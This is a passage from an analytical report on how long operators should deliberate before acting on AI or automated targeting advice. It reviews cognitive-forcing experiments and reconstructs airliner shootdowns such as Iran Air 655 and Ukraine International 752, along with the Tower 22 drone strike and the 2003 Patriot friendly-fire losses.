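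*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing, a set of techniques from medicine and aviation that make people think before they accept an answer. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others had to wait 30 seconds for it, give their own answer first, or click a button to ask for it.

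When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the three forcing designs. The forcing designs removed only part of the harm. People using them chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, compared with 49% for people with no AI. Results for the 30-second wait did not differ significantly from those for the button, so the length of the delay may have mattered little.

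Overall accuracy hardly changed (57% with forcing and 56% without), which suggests that people also rejected some good advice. An armed force might accept that trade-off if bombing the wrong vehicle is worse than missing a launcher. People found the forcing designs more complex, and they handled the AI's mistakes best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking.

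In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by working through a set of rules. About half of them saw timers on the screen. A medicine that worked but was not the best earned half marks. The results for two of the designs were as follows.

| Design | Time per answer | Bad advice followed | Accuracy |
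|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once, no timer | 76 s | 41% | 77% |
| Own answer first, no timer | 79 s | 36% | 79% |
| Advice at once, timer | 41 s | 59% | 74% |
| Own answer first, timer | 55 s | 44% | 76% |

When people under time pressure gave their own answer before seeing advice, they relied much less on bad advice, but they took 14 seconds longer and were not significantly more accurate. If a strike cell spent an extra 14 seconds on each launcher, and launchers stayed in place for ten minutes on average, the delay would let about 2% of them get away.

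In a separate experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off between five-minute blocks. People who had worked with a timer kept working quickly without one. If weapons crews behave the same way, a crew that trains only against supersonic missiles may rush a decision it has 51 seconds to make.

### Pausing after the advice

Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested something closer to a minimum deliberation time. For each science question, people gave an answer, saw an AI's advice, gave a final answer and then rated their trust in the AI out of ten. When the rating was above eight, the researchers made people wait ten seconds after seeing the next piece of advice. These people accepted less bad advice and gave more accurate answers. The groups had only about 30 people each, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

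When trust was below five, the researchers instead showed the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice, and this didn't help. Such messages may also change what people think of the software without making them look at the evidence. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020) reports that people trust algorithms less when they answer slowly. Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* warns that people may instead take a long wait as a sign of quality. A force that locks a firing control should therefore tell operators that the delay is a rule, so they don't think the software is still checking the target.

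Some forcing designs fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three such designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, cites research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

A badly placed check can also discourage operators from challenging the machine's advice. *SimClinician* (2025) simulated psychologists working with an AI and found that they accepted its advice much more often when they had to click to confirm an override. The simulation had this tendency built in, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. But designers can easily avoid this risk by requiring the extra step to approve a strike and letting operators reject one immediately.

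### Idle waits and filled waits

An idle wait only makes the operator let time pass, while a filled wait requires the operator to do something that could change the decision. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) draws a similar distinction between waiting periods, which give an impulse time to fade, and prompts that interrupt people who are acting automatically. An analyst approving the eightieth target of the day is probably acting from habit, and a five-second idle wait may do little to interrupt it.

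During the pause, the operator could state what evidence would show that the target is civilian, and then look for it. In the farmhouse example, this might be a tractor's wheels under the cover that seems to hide a missile. The operator could also check a second source, such as another sensor, or a colleague could argue that the target is civilian.

The wording of the question matters. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to say what would happen if a step changed. Those who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work less often, although people considered the "what if" questions more helpful. Neither group differed significantly from people who had no questions. When the analysis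 adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group had lower odds of a correct judgement than the group with no questions. These results are weak support for any particular question, but they are a good reason not to choose one by asking operators which they prefer.

Questions can also make people too doubtful. *Engaging with AI* (2025) warns that reflective questions may lead people to overthink and to reject good advice. An operator asked only to name doubts will usually find some, so the task should include looking for evidence that could settle them.

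*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) points out that existing forcing designs explain only the machine's preferred answer and give people little help with the alternatives. A display could instead list the evidence for "launcher" beside the evidence for "lorry". This would also make checking quicker, which seems to matter. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

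The table compares the time each task takes with the time available in the earlier examples. The task times are assumptions and apply to a trained operator who has the information close at hand.

| Task | Time needed | Supersonic missile (7 s) | Subsonic missile (51 s) | Launcher (about 75 s worthwhile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State what would show the target to be civilian | 10 s | Too long | Fits | Fits |
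| Check a second source | 30 s | Too long | Fits | Fits |
| Hear a dissenter | 45 s | Too long | Fits, but rules out a second shot | Fits |
| All three in turn | 85 s | Too long | Too long | Slightly too long |

Staff can do all three for a building on a target list. For the launcher, one person could check the second source while another prepares the case against attacking. For the supersonic missile, the crew would have to ask these questions before the encounter, when they set the conditions for automatic fire.

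The operator must also be free to do the task during the pause. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns that a fighter pilot who supervises armed drones and chooses quickly from a drone's list of targets might overlook a civilian aircraft that the software had wrongly marked as a threat. A ten-second lock may not help if the pilot is busy flying during that time.

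### Pausing only where the risk is high

If every recommendation brings up the same question, operators may soon answer it without thinking. *Who Does What?* mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians, and La Rosa and Beretta, in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems*, warn that too much friction can lead to frustration and habituation. Participants spent about 15 minutes on average in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment and under 40 in Swaroop and colleagues', so neither experiment could show what happens after months of daily use.

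A force can keep checks rare by requiring them only for certain recommendations. It could require a check when the software reports low confidence, since those recommendations should be the most likely to be wrong. It could also require one for target types the software has rarely processed, because its reported confidence may be unreliable for them, and when civil traffic is nearby, because a mistake would do more harm even if it were no more likely.

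*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi et al., 2020) tested the use of confidence. In the first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course while seeing an AI's prediction. When the researchers deliberately showed a wrong prediction, people rejected it 48% of the time with 10 seconds to decide and 67% with 25 seconds.

In a larger experiment with 479 people, some had 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high, while others had about 17.5 seconds for every question. Varying the time made no significant difference unless people also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. On questions where the AI was unsure and wrong, people who had both varied time and confidence labels were right 44% of the time, compared with 36% for those with a constant time, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better. No group saw the labels without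 the change in timing, so the labels may have caused most of the improvement.

Srinivasan and Thomason also found that showing people reasons why the AI might be wrong generally worked better when done only at moments of high trust than when done every time. The selective version reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10–23%. But it relied on people reporting their trust after each question, and the researchers could not accurately infer trust from behaviour.

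The main danger of selective checks is that the trigger may miss the recommendations that most need checking. The experimental US Air Force system mentioned earlier, which was usually wrong but highly confident, would rarely have set off a low-confidence trigger. Operators may also treat the absence of a check as a sign that the target is safe to attack. Swaroop and colleagues found something similar when they mixed their designs. Without time pressure, people who saw advice immediately on only some questions relied on it more for those questions than people who always saw it immediately. This difference disappeared when a timer was running.

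Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping some minimum time even for high-confidence recommendations, in case the confidence is wrong. A force can also trigger a pause using criteria that don't depend on the software's confidence, such as distance from an air route or whether the target type was covered in testing. Checking a small random sample of the recommendations that don't trigger a pause would reveal mistakes these criteria miss.

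### Ten seconds for some or one second for all

Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong, and the force can accept 1,000 seconds of delay in total. It could impose a one-second wait on every recommendation, or require a ten-second check, such as a look at a second sensor, on the 100 that a trigger marks as riskiest. Assume the check catches 40% of the errors it covers, and the wait, which is too short for any new information to arrive, catches 2%.

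| Errors among the 100 flagged | Caught by ten-second checks | Caught by one-second waits |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 1 |
| 5, as in a random sample | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |

The checks catch more errors when

share of all errors that the trigger flags × share of those that the check catches > share that the wait catches.

The result depends heavily on how many errors a one-second wait catches. If it caught 10% of the errors, or five, the trigger would have to flag at least 13 of the 50 for the checks to do better. One second can help an analyst who is still looking. Under the earlier square-root rule, analysts who have viewed each of 1,000 vehicles for five seconds would avoid about 17 errors by spending one more second on each, but only about 12 by spending ten more seconds on each of a random 100, because the first extra seconds help most. Selective checks therefore need either a good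 trigger or a task that brings in new information.

If all the targets were launchers that stayed in place for ten minutes on average, both plans would lose about 1.7 of them. Their losses differ when there is a fixed deadline. A crew with seven seconds to decide has time for the one-second wait but not the ten-second check, so the software should confirm that the check fits within the decision window before requiring it.

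### Applying the results to weapons

Two experiments on military decisions, described earlier, made people answer before they saw any advice. The people tested by Holbrook and colleagues had only a brief memory to go on, and they still often gave way to the robot. The West Point cadets tested by Kahn and colleagues could recognise many of the aircraft, and they seldom switched to a wrong answer in the easier rounds. Answering first probably does little to protect an operator who has no good basis for an answer. But because everyone answered first, the experiments can't show how much it helped.

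*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on teams of people and AI, describes simulated military decisions in which people lost trust in an AI that disregarded ethical principles, such as by harming civilians. This finding has little bearing on how long people should wait.

The civilian results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size. Hurried people will probably follow bad advice more often in a strike cell too, since that fits the general tradeoff between speed and accuracy. But a force can't work out from an experiment that used a puzzle about aliens whether its analysts need 10 seconds or 40. Its analysts have more training than the people in these experiments, and they may also have used the same software every day for a year and stopped questioning it.

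La Rosa and Beretta add that friction designed for one person and one machine may not work in an organisation with several levels. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each wait ten seconds with the same video, the force has spent 30 seconds and gained no information. It would be better to give each of them something different to check.

A force can test a pause in its own simulators before requiring it in combat. Operators could work through recorded cases, some with faulty recommendations, under three conditions: no pause, a ten-second lock, and a ten-second check of a second source. Testers would count the civilian targets approved and the real targets lost, then repeat the exercise after three months of normal use. If operators make as many mistakes with the lock as with no pause, the force should remove the lock or replace it with the check.

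## Air defence near civil aircraft

Operators in a simulator know that no missile is coming, but investigators have reconstructed two real airliner shootdowns almost second by second, showing how long the crews had and how they used the time. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after the ship's captain received false reports about the aircraft. In 2020 an Iranian missile launcher shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. By Iran's account, the operator failed to reach his commanders and fired anyway.

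### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Vincennes shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and the formal comments, called endorsements, of his superiors General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the ship's computer tapes, which had recorded the aircraft's position, height and transponder code. Times in the table are GMT.

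| Time | Distance from ship | Recorded height | What happened on board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 87 km | 900 ft | An operator labels the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:49–06:50 | 74–63 km | 4,000–6,000 ft | The crew starts to radio warnings. An operator reports a military transponder code, and word spreads that the aircraft is an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 52 km | About 7,000 ft | The ship tells headquarters it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away. One officer says it may be an airliner |
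| 06:52 | 37 km | About 10,000 ft | Captain Will Rogers holds fire. He orders the crew to point a fire-control radar at the aircraft, but they don't get one assigned until after he turns the firing key |
| 06:53 | 30–22 km | 11,000–12,000 ft | A petty officer starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 21 km | 12,400 ft | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | The first of two missiles leaves the ship |
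| 06:54:43 | 15 km | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The "assumed enemy" label came from a standing order covering every aircraft that took off from Iran. The rules of engagement required positive identification before an attack, except when an aircraft showed hostile intent, which Rogers could infer if it flew towards him and ignored warnings. In practice, the crew treated the aircraft as hostile until something showed otherwise. Crowe defended this, writing that proof to the contrary "never came". Crist approved of the decision to fire but took steps to correct the order about labels.

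One operator checked the airline timetable when the aircraft appeared. Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 but had left 27 minutes late, and he didn't connect it with the aircraft. He then reported that the aircraft was sending the military code, although it sent only its civilian code. He had aimed his equipment at Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew on. He probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

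The crew counted the aircraft's failure to answer their warnings as evidence of an attack, though they should have expected much the same silence from an airliner. They sent some warnings on a military frequency, where American briefers had told ships' crews not to expect airliners to answer. They sent others on the civil distress frequency, but Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with take-off and air traffic control to listen to it. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute cites a later Navy report that only one, sent by another ship about 40 seconds before the launch, was unmistakable. The fire-control radar that Rogers ordered would not have warned the pilot either, because airliners don't normally carry equipment that detects it.

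The report of a descent was wrong, and the petty officer's own display showed the aircraft climbing. Fogarty suggested that the petty officer may have called out the decreasing distance to the aircraft and listeners took it for height, or that he mixed up the two numbers himself. Two Navy medical specialists instead proposed "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the petty officer was convinced an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously made the evidence fit. Three others agreed that the aircraft was descending, but nobody could establish that they had reached that view independently. The officer advising Rogers passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said. Rogers was watching large screens that couldn't show current height.

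### What more time would have changed

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat. For much of that time he was directing the gun battle, with one gun jammed and the ship turning so sharply that books and equipment fell off the desks. Crist thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

Checking the height would have taken a few seconds. Between 20 and 30 seconds passed from the first report of a descent to the decision, and another 17 from when Rogers turned the firing key to the launch. A five-second minimum deliberation time would have expired long before he turned the key. A rule requiring someone to read the recorded height aloud before the captain fired could have exposed the error without delaying the shot. Even if the check had added ten seconds, the aircraft would have come only about 2 km closer.

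Crist and Crowe disagreed about whether reporting the correct height would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Fogarty came closer to Crist's view, concluding that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer data. All three may be claiming to know more about Rogers's state of mind than anyone can, but they agree that the data were right and the spoken reports were wrong.

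A longer wait without any new check might have made things worse, because the petty officer was repeating his reports at every gap in the conversation and was shouting by the end. Crist wanted the Navy to use battle simulations to test how stress affects crews. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, and senior officers to confirm any report that changes the crew's assessment of an aircraft just before the captain fires. Crowe's proposals would slow the crew very little and address the mistake more directly than a longer pause would.

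The crew could also have considered how often each kind of aircraft left Bandar Abbas. The airport had ten civilian flights scheduled that day, while F-14s had flown about one patrol a day over the previous week, so an unidentified departure was more likely to be an airliner before considering other evidence. But the crew did have other evidence. The last two F-14 patrols had been at a similar time of morning, Iranian fighters had flown during a battle in April, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. The crew also had little experience of airliners that didn't answer. American ships in the area had challenged 150 aircraft in the previous month, and only two were commercial.

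### The same aircraft seen from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and shared radar data with the Vincennes. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he judged it no threat. He told the U.S. Naval Institute that it was climbing, slow and giving off no radar signals, that it was well within range of his missiles, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Members of his crew had read the transponder code as that of an airliner. Two of them remembered reporting this to an officer, who didn't remember hearing it.

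Carlson had an easier decision, because the aircraft was passing his ship rather than heading for it and he wasn't in a gun battle. But his decision shows that a captain who mistook the aircraft for a fighter could still see no reason to fire, because he looked at what it was doing.

When Carlson heard that Rogers intended to shoot, he was astonished and went through the evidence again. Then he thought, "He must know something I don't know." Rogers had a more capable ship and an intelligence team, and headquarters had just put the Sides under his control. Carlson had judged the threat correctly, but nobody asked for his opinion, and he later accepted some responsibility for not speaking up. A commander in Rogers's position could ask a nearby ship for its reading of the track before announcing what he thinks it is.

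Some of the time pressure may have been avoidable. The article cites Crowe's later testimony to Congress that the gunboats turned towards the Vincennes only after Rogers had permission to fire on them, by which time the ship was in Iranian waters. Fogarty had accepted that the boats were closing in and that some had earlier fired at the ship's helicopter. Rogers said he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under his protection. But if he had kept his distance, his crew could probably have given the airliner their full attention.

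### Ukraine International 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. It expected retaliation, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and moved launchers around Tehran. The city's international airport stayed open. Just over four hours after the attack, a Boeing 737 took off with 176 people on board, and a Russian-made SA-15 short-range launcher shot it down, killing everyone.

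For the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of officials compared Iran's final report with public evidence and classified intelligence. Canada was not neutral, since it had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to seek reparations, but the team found no reason to doubt the times Iran gave.

| Tehran time | Seconds after the operator saw a threat | Event |
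|---|---|---|
| 06:13:56 | 0 | The operator classes the aircraft as a threat |
| 06:14:19 | 23 | He tries to report it to a coordination centre, but the message doesn't get through |
| 06:14:39 | 43 | He fires a missile without approval |
| 06:14:56 | 60 | The missile explodes |
| 06:15:09 | 73 | He fires a second missile |
| 06:18:23 | 267 | The aircraft hits the ground |

Iranian officials denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, then said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". By Iran's own timeline, the operator had 43 seconds. Hajizadeh may have meant only the time after the failed call, but even that was 20 seconds. After the first launch, the operator had another 30 seconds before he fired again.

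He may still have felt rushed. If he thought a cruise missile was 12 km away and flying at 250 metres per second, he would have expected it to arrive in 48 seconds. His own missile took 17 seconds to reach the airliner, so he would have had about 30 seconds to decide. A crew on such a launcher also knows that an attacking air force usually attacks air defences first.

The launcher's direction system was off by about 105 degrees. The airliner was climbing away from the airport, which was southeast of the launcher, but on the operator's screen it would have seemed to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. At a range of 10 km, an error of that size shows an aircraft about 16 km from its true position. Studying the same screen for another minute would not have corrected it. The error didn't affect height or speed, so the operator might have noticed that the aircraft he took for a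 cruise missile was climbing, although the Canadian team could not establish how precisely the launcher displayed height. The team also could not tell whether the launcher could read the airliner's transponder, since Russian military equipment often uses a different frequency band.

His commanders had better chances to find the fault. Iran blames a 100-metre move at 04:54 for the misalignment and maintains that the launcher was then on standby until 06:07. The Canadian team doubts both claims, because such a short move shouldn't misalign the system and a crew on the highest alert would be unlikely to switch off its radar. If the launcher was running, it could have tracked the four airliners that left the airport between 04:54 and Flight 752's departure, and one comparison with air traffic control's radar would have revealed the error. If it was on standby, its commanders had only minutes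 to notice the error.

Iranian procedure required the operator to get approval before firing, and the Government of Canada found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that he fired without it. Hajizadeh suggested that jamming or an overloaded network had blocked the message. The Canadian team found no evidence of jamming and thought overload more likely. With more time, the operator could have called again, but that call might also have failed on an overloaded network. A firm rule to hold fire when nobody answers would have saved the aircraft, however little time he had.

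Time pressure may explain why he broke the rule, but not why commanders left him with a misaligned launcher, an unreliable link and a firing control that worked without their approval. He also had chances to stop after the first launch. Missile experts told the Canadian team that he could probably have cut off the missile's guidance at any point before it reached the aircraft.

### Other airliners

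Four other cases differ widely in how much time the people firing had.

| Flight | Deaths | Time available | What they misread | Whether they skipped a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air 007, 1983 | 269 | About two hours of tracking, but only minutes before it left Soviet airspace | Soviet commanders took an off-course airliner for an American spy plane | Yes. The fighter pilot didn't call it on the civil distress frequency |
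| Siberia Airlines 1812, 2001 | 78 | No deadline, because this was a Ukrainian training exercise | A missile meant for a target drone apparently homed in on the airliner | The airliner's route stayed open within the missile's range |
| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | 298 | Unknown | The launcher's crew probably took it for a Ukrainian military aircraft | Unknown |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | 38 | Unknown | Air defences may have mistaken it for a drone, or hit it while firing at one | Unknown |

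The Soviet Union had enough time to identify the Korean airliner, but its commanders feared that the intruder would escape, as it had over Kamchatka earlier that night when fighters failed to intercept it. The Siberia Airlines case involved no threat, and Ukraine later disputed that its missile was responsible. A longer pause before firing would probably not have helped in that case unless somebody had used it to look for civil traffic far beyond the target.

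An Azerbaijan Airlines aircraft was about to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, on 25 December 2024 when something struck it twice in quick succession, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kazakhstan investigation into Aktau plane crash concludes external objects caused disaster* (2025). It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 29 of the 67 people on board survived. Kazakh investigators later concluded that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage but could not establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. The Azerbaijani news agency Report attributes the hit to a Russian Pantsir-S system and says Russian electronic warfare had reportedly disabled the aircraft's communications.

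In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles had exploded near the aircraft while air defences were dealing with Ukrainian drones. In April 2026 Russia and Azerbaijan announced a settlement that included compensation, according to *Russia and Azerbaijan Agree on Compensation for the AZAL Plane Crash* (Petrova, 2026). The technical inquiry continued, and Caucasian Knot's *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation into the AZAL* (2026) reported in May that a final report was still to come. Investigators would need the battery's records to work out how long its crew had to decide.

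### USS Stark and the danger of holding fire

The crew of the Vincennes knew that a ship that waited could be hit. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi fighter fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Gulf, apparently by mistake. The Stark's crew had tracked the fighter and radioed it but did not fire, and 37 sailors died. The United States then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that commanders didn't have to wait for the first shot. Fogarty lists the attack on the Stark among the reasons for Rogers's decision.

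Crowe defended Rogers on the grounds that a captain under threat can't reasonably be expected to clear up every ambiguity and still protect his crew. Iranian aircraft carried Maverick missiles, which could hit a ship from 13 nautical miles (24 km) and needed no radar lock that might warn it. Flight 655 was already within that range when Rogers turned the firing key. He had also shown restraint by holding fire when it passed 37 km, the distance at which he had said he would shoot.

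However, no required check delayed the Stark's crew. They failed to recognise the attack until a lookout saw a missile seconds before it hit. The Navy's inquiry found that the existing rules had already allowed the ship to defend itself, and criticised the crew's readiness. Permission to fire sooner does little to help a crew that hasn't realised it is under attack. The Stark could also have prepared its decoys and close-in gun as the fighter approached, without firing at anyone.

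The two cases give a rough idea of how sure a captain should be of an attack before firing. Suppose that shooting down an airliner would kill 290 people and that failing to stop an attacker would kill 37. If all these lives count equally, the captain should fire only when the chance of an attack is above 290/(290 + 37), or about 89%. If an attack would kill 200 sailors, the threshold falls to about 59%. Giving extra weight to the crew's lives lowers it further. These figures apply only when the captain can't wait any longer.

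### Closing airspace and warning airlines

Keeping airliners out of range is the safest way to avoid hitting one. On the morning Iran shot down Flight 752, the airport had handled 21 landings and nine departures before that flight took off. Iranian officials had rated the risk to departing flights as low. But even if the chance of a mistaken shot were only one in 1,000 per flight, with 150 people on board each, 30 flights would mean 4.5 expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for the sake of avoiding several hours of delays.

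Closing the airspace also helps the defenders. With no airliners about, an unidentified aircraft is much more likely to be hostile, so a crew can fire sooner with less risk of a terrible mistake. The main military objection is that an early closure may warn the enemy of an attack. That objection was weak by the time Flight 752 left, because Iranian media had been reporting the missile attack since 02:27. Controllers stopped using four airways near the Iraqi border at about 05:15, but Iran issued no warning to airlines around Tehran. American regulators had issued a notice at 03:40 barring their own airlines from Iranian airspace, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list.

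An airspace closure has to cover the distance and altitude the weapon can reach. An SA-15 can hit targets up to about 16 km away and 6 km high, so a closure for that launcher alone could have been small, or its commanders could have moved it away from the departure route. The missile in the Siberian case travelled about 250 km, so the closure there would have had to be much larger. In 2014 Ukraine had closed the airspace over its eastern war zone only up to 32,000 feet, and Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down at 33,000 feet.

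The US Navy couldn't close the Gulf, where civil air routes crossed at least half of the navigable water. Fogarty proposed that airliners climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the Gulf, because warship crews were unlikely to see an aircraft at that height as a threat. Flights would have taken longer and used more fuel, but no warship would have had to wait longer before firing.

### Flight data, default holds and firing authority

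Where airliners keep flying, air defence crews need to know where the aircraft are. A timetable isn't enough, because flights can leave late. Flight 655 and Flight 752 both did, the second because the airline had to unload baggage. The Vincennes had only one radio for civil frequencies, and retuning it could take more than an hour, so its crew couldn't easily ask an air traffic controller about the aircraft. In Tehran, the military had approved Flight 752's departure 17 minutes before take-off, so some part of the armed forces knew about the flight, but the Canadian team could not find out whether anyone had told the launcher's crew.

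Air traffic control could send each battery a live picture of civil flights. Crews with older equipment can mark the civil routes on their radar screens and confirm them with their commanders, as crews in some countries do. They can also use airliners to test their equipment. If a battery and air traffic control disagree about where a departing flight is, the battery should not fire until somebody finds out why. Jamming may cut off the live picture, so crews need a rule for that case.

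A default hold would forbid firing at aircraft that use an airway, send a civil code and fly like an airliner, but an enemy could exploit this rule. Iranian military aircraft had sent civilian codes and followed commercial routes, and Iraqi aircraft had used airways on their way to attack ships. Crowe therefore gave little weight to Flight 655's presence in an airway.

A hold that ended automatically at ten nautical miles (19 km) would have made Rogers wait only 14 seconds longer than he did. To save the airliner, the Navy would have had to require a confirmed sign of attack before firing, such as a dive checked against the recorded height. That requirement would expose a ship to an attacker who stays level and launches a Maverick from a distance. The risk may be acceptable for a ship with working decoys and close-in guns, especially on a route that carries hundreds of airliners for every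 attacker.

Forces can also leave the decision to fire with someone above the launcher crew, but that person needs information the crew lacks. Rogers's headquarters approved his plan within seconds but required a warning first. It had no live radar data of its own and relied on the same mistaken report that the aircraft was an F-14, so its approval added little protection. An officer in Tehran with the civil radar picture could have stopped the attack on Flight 752 if the communications link had worked.

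If a launcher can't fire without approval, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link that carries the approval. Iran might give crews a second link and let them fire without approval in narrow circumstances, such as when something low and fast is heading straight for the launcher. A target's apparent direction shouldn't be enough on its own, since the equipment may be misaligned. For launchers beside an international airport, commanders could go further and physically lock the firing control until headquarters releases it. They would then have to either accept that a jammed launcher might be lost or move the launcher elsewhere.

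## Counter-drone defence and friendly aircraft

A crew has two moral reasons to deliberate before firing at an apparent drone. It may be an aircraft with people on board, and its wreckage may fall on someone. Otherwise, shooting down a harmless drone destroys only a machine, whereas shooting down an airliner may kill hundreds of people.

Drones are usually slower than missiles, so a crew has more time to decide. But they are cheap enough to send in large numbers, and a crew with about two and a half minutes to decide on one drone may have only seconds for each of twenty. Commanders often send fighters to help, which puts friendly aircrew where other defenders are looking for targets. Many forces also fly their own drones. Speed is a poor way to tell all these apart, because an attack drone flying at 50 metres per second is about as fast as a helicopter or a light aircraft.

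A large attack drone may carry 50 kg of explosive, which can still go off when the drone hits the ground after it is shot down. The drone flies about 3 km in a minute, so a crew that waits can sometimes bring it down over fields instead of flats. Waiting protects nobody if the drone is already over the town it is going to hit.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 an attack drone hit the living quarters of Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70 people. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the Army's inquiry, but the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500 pages.

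About 90 minutes before the strike, an intelligence report warned that militias had discussed attacking American forces in the area. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone return to the base. A minute later, the radar showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew was following the friendly drone with their camera. The attack drone exploded four minutes after the object appeared.

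Investigators blamed the crew for failing to "interrogate or assess" the object. Crew members said they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. FLYING's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* covered an early report suggesting that the crew had confused the attack drone with the returning one. The inquiry found instead that the returning drone's landing may have distracted the crew, and that the attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with it.

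The crew's members were unsure of their roles, and an enlisted leader was in charge instead of an officer, even though leaders thought an attack was most likely at night. Investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions", although no approval rule or waiting period held it back. People who doubt their authority tend to wait for someone else to decide, which causes unintended delay.

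A quicker decision to fire would not have helped, because the base had nothing to fire. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused its requests for a system that could shoot down drones and for a better radar. The inquiry lists only electronic defences, such as jammers. (The Intercept (2024) had cited an earlier press report that the base also had Coyote interceptors, which the Army had not confirmed.)

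The crew could still have told everyone to take cover. Even if they had spent a minute checking the object, people would have had three minutes to reach the bunkers. An order to take cover doesn't require positive identification, because if the object had been a bird, 350 people would only have lost some sleep. People would learn to ignore the siren after too many false alarms, so a crew might sound it only for unexplained objects heading for the base.

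The Army later cut the night shift from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders to the base and increased training. It would also help to require one person to watch a returning drone while a second watches the rest of the sky.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March when a battery's software classed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery sent a coded "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply.

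The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry, which concluded that the Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault the aircrew didn't know about, most likely a power failure. The Patriot battery could not fall back on a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

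The board also found that the crew had "about one minute to decide whether to engage". Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, but the board is the better source because it had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The shorter figure may refer to the time allowed to veto a launch, which could be ten seconds even if the crew had a minute to consider the track. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, writes that Patriot operators had ten seconds to veto a solution proposed by the computer.

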